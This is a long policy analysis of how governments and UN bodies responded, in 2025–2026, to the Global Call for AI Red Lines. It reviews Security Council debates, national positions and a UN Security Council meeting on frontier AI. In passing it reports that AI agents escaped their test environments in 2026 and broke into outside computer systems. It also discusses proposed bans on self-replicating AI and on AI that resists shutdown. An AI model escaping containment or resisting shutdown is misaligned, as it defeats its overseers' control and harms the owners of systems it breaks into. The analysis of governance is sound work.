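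A delegation's support for AI rules in general is very weak evidence that the call influenced it. All 193 member states had joined the consensus on the General Assembly's first AI resolution in March 2024, so a delegation that asked for safe and trustworthy AI was repeating agreed language. Backing a prohibition that matches the call commits a government to more, but it suggests that the campaign had an effect only if the position is new. Use of the term "red lines" is better evidence, though the scientists who met in Beijing had already applied it to AI eighteen months earlier.

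The order isn't strict. A government that sponsored a ban on self-replicating AI without mentioning the call would have done far more for it than one that praised it in a speech.

Canada's part in the Mine Ban Treaty is an example of the strongest response a government can give to such a call. In October 1996 about 50 governments that supported a ban on anti-personnel mines met in Ottawa. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to come back and sign a treaty by the end of the following year. Governments then negotiated one outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, and 122 of them signed it in December 1997.

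That took about 14 months, slightly less than the organisers of the call allowed, so a deadline of this length is not absurd in itself. But Canada also acted as host and supplied a diplomatic service, and dozens of governments already agreed on what they wanted to ban. In September 2025 the campaign had set a date but had none of these advantages.

### What the Security Council's members asked for

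The Council's debate on AI, held from 24 to 26 September, is the best place to look for delegations taking up the call. Bengio mentioned the campaign for red lines in his opening briefing, and 76 member states spoke after him. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* is a software-generated transcript of the speeches. It names Bengio as "Joshua Vencio" and attributes a speech that almost certainly came from Liechtenstein to "the Lithuanian State". The United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a summary of the first day by UN press officers, confirms the wording of the American statement. Neither text is an official record, so fine distinctions of wording are weak evidence.

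All 15 Council members spoke on the first day.

| Delegation | Main position on 24 September | Strongest response |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Clear rules for military AI; only a human may decide to use lethal force | Matching prohibition |
| China | Keep AI under human control; prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention | Matching prohibition |
| France | No life-or-death decision for a weapon without any human control; a future international instrument | Matching prohibition |
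| Pakistan | Prohibit applications without meaningful human control | Matching prohibition |
| Panama | Reject systems that make lethal decisions without effective human intervention; an urgent international framework | Matching prohibition |
| Denmark | Human control over decisions, including for AI-enabled weapons; a cohesive global framework | Borderline |
| Sierra Leone | Prohibit the use of generative AI tools against civilians; a global governance framework | Borderline |
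| Greece | New mechanisms to govern AI, together with investment in defensive military AI | General rules |
| Guyana | Robust regulation in line with international law | General rules |
| Slovenia | Regular briefings to the Council; decisions on AI guided by international law | General rules |
| Somalia | Clear global standards, with guidelines from the Council | General rules |
| South Korea | Common global norms and responsible use | General rules |
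| United Kingdom | Safeguards for military AI; resilience in society | General rules, weakly |
| Russia | Universal agreements through the UN, but not through the Council | General rules, with objections |
| United States | Rejects centralised international control of AI | None |

Five members clearly backed a prohibition from the campaign's list, in each case the one on weapons that kill people without human control. Denmark and Sierra Leone are harder to classify. Denmark's representative said AI-enabled weapons must be under human control but did not ask for a ban on those that aren't. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted an "outright prohibition" on using generative AI tools against civilians and civilian infrastructure. That is absolute, as a red line must be, but it does not match any of the campaign's examples, and the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon.

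Even the five differed in what they wanted. China wanted to "prevent the emergence" of such weapons, which could mean a treaty or merely restraint. A word seems to be missing from the transcript of the Pakistani defence minister's sentence, so it is unclear whether he wanted to prohibit only weapons without human control or a wider range of military AI. France supported an international instrument but wanted the expert talks on it to continue beyond 2026, although Guterres had just asked for a treaty by that year.

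None of the 15 proposed a ban on AI that copies or improves itself, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, or resists being shut down, though some accepted a good part of the campaign's warning. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, warned of a dystopian future if AI escaped human control. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton, one of the campaign's best-known messengers, who had compared today's AI to a very cute tiger cub, but he asked only for common norms. David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, told the Council that superintelligence was on the horizon. He asked for resilience, by which he meant learning to use the tools and embedding them safely in society.

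Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, replied directly to Bengio at the end of her speech. She addressed his remarks on transparency and the lack of trust between countries, but not his sentence on red lines, which was easy to miss.

Russia's position was the most awkward for the campaign after the American one. Its representative warned that a race to develop AI without matching efforts on safety could pose an existential risk to humanity. But he objected to the rules he thought Western countries were imposing, because they divided AI applications "into good and bad", as red lines do, and let a small group of states decide which was which. He wanted universal agreements that states would negotiate as equals, and considered the Security Council the wrong place for this. A list of red lines from a coalition of willing states, one of the organisers' planned routes, would face his objection,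 though a list from the General Assembly might not.

### The claim that almost all members were in favour

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie has said that almost all Council members favoured AI regulation or red lines. Taken literally, this is correct, since 14 of the 15 supported international rules of some kind. The total is still 12 without the United Kingdom and Russia, which are doubtful because Lammy said little about regulation beyond the military and Russia attacked the regulation that others had in mind.

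The claim depends almost entirely on the word "or", though. None of the 15 used the term "red lines". If a matching prohibition counts as support for a red line, five qualify, or seven with the borderline cases, and all of them referred to the use of force. A reader who knew Segerie only as an organiser of the call could easily conclude that the Council had been close to supporting it.

Positions on autonomous weapons are also poor evidence that the campaign changed anyone's mind, because the argument over these weapons is much older than the call. UN Geneva (2024) reported that Guterres asked the Council for the same ban in December 2024, and that he had called for it before. Several delegations referred to earlier commitments in their speeches. China cited its 2021 paper on military AI, and Denmark cited a declaration from Paris on keeping human control over AI-enabled weapons.

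The debate was not a response to the campaign either. The Council had already held formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, and informal ones in December 2023 and April 2025. According to Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a forecast of the Council's work in September, South Korea planned the debate as the signature event of its month as president. South Korea circulated a concept paper on 18 September, four days before the launch. Ministries usually prepare statements for such an event well in advance, and a delegation would have had two days after the launch to add anything about the call.

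Comparing what each government said in December 2024 with what it said in September 2025 would be a better test of influence. The clearest change among the permanent members went against the campaign. The United States had convened the December meeting, but nine months later its representative rejected international control of AI.

Segerie may only have meant that the Council was receptive to rules, which the debate does support. The organisers could also use the debate to identify governments to approach. Panama would have been a strong candidate, since its foreign minister also asked for independent audits of AI systems and argued that private companies could not continue to escape public scrutiny.

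### Guatemala's three red lines

Guatemala was not a member of the Council, so its foreign minister, Carlos Ramiro Martínez, had to wait until the second day to speak. The United Nations lists him among the speakers in a session that resumed at 3 p.m. on 25 September and lasted just over three hours. The launch of the Dialogue was due to start elsewhere in the building at the same time, so many of the people most interested in AI governance were probably not there.

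According to the United Nations transcript of that day, Martínez suggested that the Council "could consider establishing red lines" for AI development that threatens international peace and security. He named autonomous replication, help with creating weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly uses its improved abilities to improve itself further.

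This was much more specific than anything the Council's own members had proposed. All three examples are behaviour red lines, the kind with the least history in diplomacy. He also asked for human control over nuclear weapons and took seriously an appeal from Guterres and the Red Cross for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In all, the speech touched on four of the eight examples on the campaign's website at the launch, counting replication and self-improvement as one, as the site does.

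"Recursive self-improvement" is AI researchers' jargon that foreign ministers rarely use, so somebody who knew the AI safety literature had probably influenced the speech. The timing makes it plausible that this was one of the campaign's organisers, or an official who had read the call, but the present evidence doesn't establish this. Martínez did not name a source, and the Beijing statement also covered replication, self-improvement and weapons of mass destruction. Other groups working on AI safety could also have briefed his delegation.

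His wording was also cautious. "Could consider" is not a commitment, and he offered no draft, deadline or meeting. Guatemala used the campaign's central term and three of its ideas, but did not endorse the call or offer to lead a negotiation.

The Security Council was in one way a strange choice of venue, because any permanent member can veto a resolution there. The day before, the United States had rejected international control of AI, and Russia had called it premature to move sensitive AI discussions to the Council. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found the debate ironic because the Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945, while the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree.

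But the Council, unlike the General Assembly, can bind every member state without a new treaty. Morocco's representative had suggested that the Council consider an approach like its Resolution 1540 in case terrorists and other non-state actors obtained AI capabilities. That resolution, from 2004, obliges all states to have laws that stop such groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. A version for AI could cover Guatemala's third example fairly well. It would be much less useful against self-replication, because states and companies, not terrorists, build the most advanced systems.

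No other delegation used the term "red lines" during the three days. The Holy See (2025), which has observer status at the UN, came closest to the idea. Archbishop Paul Gallagher argued that technology that replaces human judgement in matters of life and death crosses "inviolable boundaries", and called for an immediate moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. Belarus's foreign minister quoted his president's warning that an AI system able to teach itself could doom humankind if it got out of control. He wanted governments to agree quickly on mechanisms for general control of AI, but did not propose a prohibition.

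### Governments the campaign needed

India's statement was discouraging for the organisers, who hoped that states would endorse a first set of red lines at the summit in New Delhi. India's representative announced the summit's dates and said that it would showcase AI's role in inclusive and sustainable development. He then argued that "stigmatization of technologies should be avoided" and that access to them for development must not be restricted. India could have accepted a ban on self-replicating AI without contradicting itself, since such a ban would hardly restrict development. But the statement suggests that India did not want its summit to produce a list of prohibitions.

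Costa Rica and Spain had most recently steered an AI agreement through the UN. Costa Rica's foreign minister said that meaningful human control could not be negotiated away, and asked for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons as soon as possible. He also wanted the next review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to examine the risks from AI. He would have been a natural partner for the campaign on its two weapons examples. Spain's foreign minister promoted the Panel and the Dialogue and asked for accountability and human supervision, but did not propose any bans.

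Japan mattered because the organisers hoped that a coalition might grow out of the Hiroshima AI process, which Japan had started. Its representative described a reporting framework, set up in February 2025, for checking whether companies follow the voluntary code of conduct. He wanted "realistic and practical efforts" towards the responsible use of military AI. This suggests that Japan preferred to improve its voluntary system before replacing it with prohibitions.

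South Korea, Singapore, India and Finland had sent officials to open AI Safety Connect, where the organisers presented the call. The first three spoke for themselves in the Council, and Iceland spoke for Finland and the other Nordic countries. Singapore's foreign minister said that nuclear deterrence assumes a human opponent with inhibitions and an instinctive value for life, and that this assumption fails if states hand strategic decisions to AI. He asked for guardrails. Iceland proposed meaningful human control as a general principle for military systems. Neither speaker mentioned red lines.

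The Philippines might have had a patriotic reason to mention the call, as Maria Ressa, who is Filipino, had announced it three days earlier. Its foreign secretary did not mention the call, but she spoke about disinformation, as Ressa had, and said that states should never leave life-and-death decisions solely to machines.

Support for a ban on autonomous weapons was much wider among states outside the Council. Portugal, Liechtenstein, Ecuador, Costa Rica, the Maldives and the Dominican Republic wanted a ban, a moratorium or a binding treaty. Mexico's deputy foreign minister doubted whether anyone could speak of responsible military use while the technology remained unpredictable. But Israel's representative warned against stigmatising new technologies and argued that AI could help armies comply with the laws of war. Thailand thought non-binding guidelines were a practical first step.

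Canada spoke on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, its representative mentioned chatbots that harm children and authoritarian states that use AI to watch activists and minorities, both of which resemble concerns in the call. She wanted the Council to affirm that international law applies to AI, and hoped this would inform the Dialogue. Canada had once invited other countries to Ottawa to sign a ban on landmines, but it made no comparable offer on AI.

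### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the American statement to the Council on 24 September. He said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to assert centralised control over AI.

His main argument was that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and stifles innovation, and so makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He said a flourishing future depends on free citizens, cooperation between statesmen and the independence of nations, not on bureaucratic management. He also said that "ideological fixations" on social equity, climate catastrophe and "so-called existential risk" endangered progress and made it harder to use AI responsibly.

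Kratsios acknowledged that improper use of AI could weaken deterrence, destabilise international relations and strengthen systems of political control. He said the United States would rely on the protections in American law for its own national security systems. He also offered AI exports to allies and trading partners, who could buy complete packages of technology from American companies and use them to build their own national AI systems.

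Kratsios's position conflicts with the call on two points. The organisers want an independent international body to check compliance, which Kratsios would almost certainly see as centralised control. They also want to prevent loss of control over AI, which he would presumably class with existential risk even though the statement avoids the word "extinction".

There is no sign, however, that he was replying to the campaign. He did not mention it, and the administration had published its AI Action Plan two months earlier. His speech is therefore no better evidence of the call's effect than the friendly speeches about autonomous weapons.

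His objection also did not cover all agreements. He spoke in favour of "dealmaking and diplomacy" and against the use of AI for political control. An agreement between governments to ban AI-driven mass surveillance, with each country enforcing it at home, would not obviously contradict anything he said, though it would achieve little without China's consent.

President Trump had shown a different side of American policy the day before, when he told the General Assembly on 23 September that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The offer was notable because in 2001 the United States had rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the convention.

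Trump's proposal does not count as uptake on any of the five levels, because he wanted to use AI for inspections, not have governments inspect AI as the campaign wants. A system that detects an illegal weapons laboratory would not stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a pathogen. But the US was offering to lead an international effort, with verification, against one of the dangers named in the call. The proposal was also the campaign's best opening with Washington, because the campaign could present a red line on AI that helps people make biological weapons as part of enforcing the convention, without mentioning existential risk or global governance.

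It is hard to judge how seriously the administration took the idea in September. Trump gave no date or draft, and Kratsios did not mention the idea when he spoke about AI and international security the next day.

### The general debate and the launch of the Dialogue

Other leaders raised AI in the general debate. The strongest passage that delegations later quoted in the Council came from Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, on 24 September. "We need global rules now for how AI can be used in weapons", he said, and he considered this as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He did not specify in that passage what the rules should forbid. Ukraine's foreign minister explained that the country also relies on AI to defend itself, so it has good reason to be careful about the details.

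Uzbekistan's president proposed in his speech an international mechanism for sharing AI applications in health care, education and industry. Many developing countries probably cared more about this kind of cooperation than about prohibitions. In the Council, Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism, and Algeria's foreign minister pointed out that Africa has 18% of the world's people but only 1% of its capacity to store and process data. A campaigner asking these governments for red lines would have needed to explain what they would get in return.

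Spain, Costa Rica, the United Arab Emirates and China were all due to speak at the opening of the Dialogue. They also spoke in the Council that week, and none used the term "red lines" there. Governments tend to reuse their positions, so the four may well have said similar things at both meetings. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes officials at the late-September meetings as speaking of the need for more international scrutiny of AI, which again is support for rules in general.

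The evidence from these places is much weaker than the evidence from the Council. The Council transcript covers all three days, so one can say with some confidence that none of the 76 member states that spoke there named the call. A transcription error could hide a mention, and states can also submit written statements to an open debate, but an endorsement is unlikely to have been missed for either reason.

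No endorsement from the general debate or the Dialogue has come to light. There were so many speeches at both that the press could easily have missed one sentence supporting red lines in a speech mostly about war or debt. An explicit endorsement from a president or prime minister is less likely to have gone unnoticed, because the organisers would have had good reason to publicise it. Delegations may also have expressed support in private, which would leave no public record and would not commit their governments to anything.

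## What governments did before the end-of-2026 deadline

As of 5 December 2026, there was no public sign that governments had agreed on AI red lines or begun negotiating them. But governments were far more worried about losing control of AI than they had been in September 2025. France had taken the subject to the Security Council, and the United States and China had begun arranging how to warn each other about AI incidents. The call may have had some influence in France, but alarming incidents over the summer and AI companies' own requests for rules better explain most of the change.

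### The five pathways

The organisers had published five possible routes to an agreement. None of them seems to have led to red lines.

| Pathway | What had happened by 5 December 2026 | Red lines and the call |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition of willing states | France made AI safety a G7 priority; the UK promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 in 2027 | No sign of a coalition for red lines |
| Scientific Panel brief | The Panel published a brief on misaligned AI agents in September | The Panel has no mandate to recommend prohibitions |
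| India summit, February | Leaders were due to issue a statement on 20 February | The organisers report no endorsement of red lines |
| Geneva Dialogue, July | The co-chairs wrote a summary, which governments did not negotiate | Red lines are not among the four areas of convergence in a UN digest |
| General Assembly resolution or ministerial statement | No sign of either | None |

On 31 December 2025, 100 days after the launch, Security Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, they stressed that any use of AI must comply with international law. The think tank sees the statement's ambiguity as an opening, because interested Council members could monitor AI's effects on security without first arguing about which body has jurisdiction. That might be useful groundwork, but the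 campaign wants new prohibitions, and existing law already binds all four governments.

France was the most obvious candidate to lead a coalition. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, in February 2026 France named AI safety as a priority of its G7 presidency, which ends on 31 December, the same day as the call's deadline. The United Kingdom may take over some of this work. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a promise by the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, to make control of AI central to the G20 when his country takes charge of it in 2027. He wants a single set of global standards for safe development. Those could include prohibitions, but standards more often set out how to test something, and the talks would start after the deadline.

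The Scientific Panel published a thematic brief on the risk from misaligned AI agents before the end of the year. The organisers had hoped for one on which red lines are clear and verifiable, but a good description of how agents escape control would still help diplomats decide what a ban on self-replication has to cover. The organisers cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which they credit with recognising red lines as an emerging idea in governance. This support is less independent than it sounds, because the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, both signed the call.

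At the India summit, the American delegation made its opposition clear before the leaders' statement was released. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the delegation's head, Michael Kratsios, as warning on the last day against "bureaucracies and centralised control". The leaders probably didn't endorse any red lines, since that would have been the campaign's greatest success so far and the organisers would surely have announced it. The organisers mention Delhi only as the site of one of their workshops and as one of several summits that show governments' interest in working together on AI.

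The Geneva Dialogue in July was never likely to do more. The co-chairs may have recorded civil society's request for prohibitions separately from the four areas of convergence, but that would not have committed any government.

Some UN technical officials prefer a less political route. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of the standardisation bureau at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, argued that technical standards are the most practical entry point in "a domain where consensus has proven elusive", according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. The ITU adopted a standard for benchmarking in March 2025. Once governments have defined a red line, a benchmark could one day help inspectors decide whether a system has crossed it.

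In the General Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation. The speakers wanted very different things. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports President Lula of Brazil's warning that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission". President Lee of South Korea worried more about inequality and announced a global AI hub that would apply the technology to problems such as climate change and food security. As Xinhua describes them, neither proposal includes a prohibition.

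A few ministers could still sign a joint statement before the new year, which would meet the modest goal on the campaign's website. They would have to arrange it quickly and probably without a large summit, since the United States is hosting the G20 in December.

### The organisers' account of their progress

According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines website, the organisers engaged with diplomats from over twenty countries and held six workshops in five countries within six months. They held workshops in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi, and two in Paris, one of them at a conference with an official G7 label. Participants included representatives from the EU, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark, and researchers from leading AI companies.

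These are useful contacts for a small campaign. Brazil and India could have raised the subject among the BRICS countries, and Canada and Japan within the G7. But the organisers do not say how senior the representatives were, and sending someone to a workshop does not commit a government to anything. The representative may even advise against the idea afterwards.

The organisers also report that red lines became the theme of a subgroup at UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The subgroup has spent months refining possible red lines and studying earlier proposals. It belongs to UNESCO's network of civil society organisations and academics, not to its member governments, so this support again comes from outside the delegations.

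In its website's account of events since the launch, the campaign lists Chinese Premier Li Qiang, US Vice President JD Vance and Pope Francis as supporters of binding international guardrails on AI. This claim is much harder to accept, and the campaign gives no quotations or dates for it.

Pope Francis died in April 2025, five months before the launch. He had called for a binding international treaty on AI in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, so he did hold this view, but he belongs among the campaign's precedents. The organisers may have meant his successor, Leo XIV. In October 2026 Leo told AI scientists that the world needs institutions, especially international ones, to put ethical principles into practice, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). His statement is favourable to the campaign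 but vaguer than a call for a treaty.

Li's best-known proposal on the subject also came before the launch. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, he suggested a world organisation for AI cooperation. Such an organisation might never prohibit anything, but he was asking for more international governance.

Vance is the least plausible of the three. In his best-known speech on AI, at the Paris summit in February 2025, he warned against excessive regulation. The administration he serves in rejected global governance of AI in Delhi and again at the UN in 2026. If he has supported binding international rules, he would be breaking with his own government's policy, and the campaign would do well to publish his words.

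### What UN officials asked for

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the most explicit appeal of 2026 for red lines, speaking in Geneva on 7 September as a session of the Human Rights Council opened. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he asked governments to agree on red lines and establish independent verification of AI safety. He also planned to write to AI companies and urge them to reduce risks immediately where they could.

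Türk addressed a narrower group of governments than the call does. He wanted common limits from those that host AI companies and those in the companies' supply chains, presumably including countries that make advanced chips. This is sensible because a handful of countries could enforce a limit through companies and factories on their own territory, while most of the UN's 193 members have no leading AI developer to inspect. The drawback is that the group's most important member is the United States.

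Türk's speech took up the call more strongly than any government had since Guatemala a year earlier, but he spoke for his UN office, not for a state. Governments brought competing proposals on AI to the same session.

Shortly before the General Assembly's session opened, António Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. He then asked states for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. At a Security Council debate on 24 November, which Xinhua covered, he said states should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also said the makers of these systems should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy.

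Stuart Russell had used the same three comparisons when he briefed reporters at the launch of the call, but they are so common in arguments for regulating AI that the resemblance proves little.

A framework like this might not include any red lines, because it could let companies carry on once they had reduced a risk far enough. Guterres supported outright prohibitions only for the use of force. On civilian AI, Türk's position was therefore much closer to the campaign's than Guterres's was.

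### France's meeting on frontier AI

On 23 September 2026, while France held the Security Council's rotating presidency, its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a ministerial meeting on frontier AI, the most capable models available. The NYU Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. A year earlier, the Council's members had proposed prohibitions only on the use of force.

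Barrot first had to justify bringing the subject to the Council, because Russia had objected in 2025 that sensitive discussions of AI did not yet belong there. France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, in fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. That would make AI a matter of international security and so part of the Council's work.

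Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said that governments now had to regulate AI. A Chinese-language report for Xinhua, 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), adds that he wanted AI's capabilities to develop no faster than people's ability to understand, evaluate and control the risks. Taken literally, this limit is stricter than most of the campaign's examples, because developers would have to stop whenever evaluators fell behind. But he seems to have offered it as a principle, without a test or a penalty to enforce it. France also proposed independent evaluation of models and legal liability for companies.

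French policy also combined caution with ambition. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit AI models themselves, and that France intended to take part in the race to build the most advanced ones. *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (Loupia, 2026) reports that he devoted an entire meeting of his defence council to AI on 14 October. Meanwhile, French companies' security obligations depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had still not debated in full session, almost two years after the EU's deadline. Macron also invited researchers and industry figures to the Élysée to discuss AI safety on 9 November, according to Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026).

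The company executives France invited to the Council came closer to proposing red lines than most ministers did. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their speeches. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The campaign's website gives a similar example of a red line. Amodei also asked for ways to verify that states keep their commitments, and for common tests of whether a model could escape control.

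Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align, monitor and control them. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the essay on the OECD's site had proposed when the call came out. The essay's approach needs an outside body to judge the evidence, but Altman's wording would also allow a company to judge its own evidence. Neither he nor Amodei had signed the call in 2025.

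Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was more sceptical. He thought frightening stories and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions about AI. He saw an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else as the main danger, and wanted more open-source AI to counter it. More open-source AI would be hard to combine with some red lines on AI behaviour, because nobody can recall or shut down a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

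In the news reports of the meeting, no government uses the term "red lines" or mentions the call. Most delegations get only a sentence or two, so the reports could easily have left out a passing reference. Reporters would probably have mentioned a proposal to negotiate red lines, since that would have been bigger news.

### The American and Chinese positions

In his General Assembly speech the day before the Council met, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, Xinhua reported. He promised to encourage the technology, "not rein it in", but also said his government would watch it closely.

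Kratsios repeated the refusal at the Council. He accepted that people were worried about control of AI but did not think this justified a pause or a new structure for global governance. He warned that international discussions "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which suggests he thought even a meeting without a decision could be a first step toward it. His position had barely changed since 2025, even though two heads of American AI companies were now asking for common international standards at the same meeting.

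The United States was more flexible in talks with China alone. President Xi Jinping arrived for a state visit that week, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two governments had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October, the NYU Center on International Cooperation was describing "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

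This kind of mechanism lets one government warn the other when an AI system does something dangerous. The warning could keep a government from mistaking a runaway system's cyberattack for a deliberate attack by the other country. The mechanism would not forbid anyone to build such a system, so it contains no red line. But to enforce a ban on self-replicating AI, governments would also have to report suspected violations to each other quickly, and a channel that worked for incidents could later be used for that. The deal also confirms that the United States objects mainly to international institutions and can still make agreements with a rival.

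China wanted almost the reverse. In a speech to the Council on 24 November, its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged support for the UN as the main channel for governing technology, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was less specific about policies. At the September meeting he had asked for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said humans must always keep the final decision in military uses of AI, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), a brief from a Chinese business news service. China already supported human control over weapons in 2025.

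In the same speech, Fu criticised exclusive groups of countries that force others to choose sides in technology. He was talking mainly about access to AI products, but China would probably object in similar terms to a G7 list of red lines. This puts the campaign in an awkward position, because the United States rejects the UN route and China distrusts agreements made by exclusive groups.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that human control over AI was the first requirement for reducing risk, but thought each country should decide on the controls for itself. The ambassador also thought international discussions should involve governments and work by consensus. Those conditions would make an independent inspectorate, which the organisers consider essential, almost impossible.

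### Barbados and autonomous weapons

Barbados, a small country without a major AI developer, hosted the meeting that came closest to the campaign's main concern. At the end of the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Guterres set the one-year target for his risk framework at the summit.

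According to Xinhua, the participants also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies create regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI, so that every country has a basic amount of computing power. The summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asked for more investment in AI capacity in developing countries.

Developing countries would have a reason to negotiate if a deal gave them access to safer AI systems in return for supporting limits on the most dangerous ones. Such a deal might be more valuable to the campaign than another declaration about risk, but it would still need money and consent from the countries that have the chips.

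Governments made the most formal progress on autonomous weapons. At a UN arms conference in Geneva on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start drawing up international rules, as The Science Diplomat reports in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to write a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

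Weapons that kill without human control are one of the campaign's ten examples, so this is the closest any government process has come to negotiating an item on its list. It still falls well short of the call's demands, because the text is due almost two years after the deadline and could end up as voluntary guidelines for using the weapons. Three days after the decision, Guterres was still urging states to begin negotiations on a binding instrument.

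The call also probably did not cause the decision. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, notes that autonomous weapons dominated international discussions of military AI long before 2023, when governments began to pay more attention to military AI as a whole.

### What changed governments' minds

No state is known to have credited the call for anything it did in 2026. France's main reported arguments for the Council meeting were the spread of dangerous expertise and the speed of AI development, and neither depends on the campaign. The call may still have influenced governments, because diplomats seldom say publicly which non-profit gave them an idea and have good reason to present a policy as their own.

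The timing suggests that incidents involving AI agents influenced governments more than the call did. The call was available to every government from September 2025, but their public positions changed little for months afterwards. In mid-2026, AI agents from leading companies escaped the environments in which their developers were testing them and broke into outside computer systems. By late September, ministers were discussing loss of control at the Security Council. Bengio opened his speech there by describing "a moment of global awakening", which he attributed to what AI agents had done in recent months. He published the speech as *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*.

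The proposals also match the incidents more closely than they match the call. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all wanted governments to report AI incidents to one another, Guterres asked for more openness about near misses, and the United States and China were arranging notifications. None of this appears in the call's statement. If the campaign had been the main influence, there would probably have been more talk of prohibitions and perhaps some mention of the end of 2026.

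On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. By mid-September, leading companies were also calling for a slowdown, as Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026) reported nine days before the Council met. At the meeting, Miliband cited the warnings of company executives, who had not signed the Global Call, as a reason to act: "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

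The organisers could reply that they helped prepare governments to act. CeSIA has collected nearly 200,000 public documents from 19 countries and international organisations to track what politicians say about AI. It found that the number of statements about AI jumped in 2023 and has kept growing since, and that loss of control is the fourth most discussed risk. Most of the preparation therefore seems to have started two years before the call. The same data could provide a better test of the campaign's influence by showing whether officials used the term "red lines" more often after September 2025 and whether the increase was larger in countries the organisers had contacted.

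The case for some influence is strongest in France. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts emphasised investment, but a year later France made AI safety a G7 priority. The incidents came several months after that, so they cannot explain the change. CeSIA is based in Paris and took part in the G7-labelled conference there. When someone congratulated CeSIA's Charbel-Raphaël Segerie on the Council meeting, he replied that CeSIA was not the only organisation pushing for safety in France and called the result a team effort.

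Segerie has also argued that an incident changes policy only if somebody turns it into a demand, and CeSIA had prepared a plan for doing so, which it carried out in the summer of 2026. On this view, policy changed because of the incidents and the campaigning together. This plausibly explains how France came to use its month chairing the Council, but it credits people who knew French officials and were ready when the incidents happened. Their years of work in Paris could have had the same effect even if they had never written the call.
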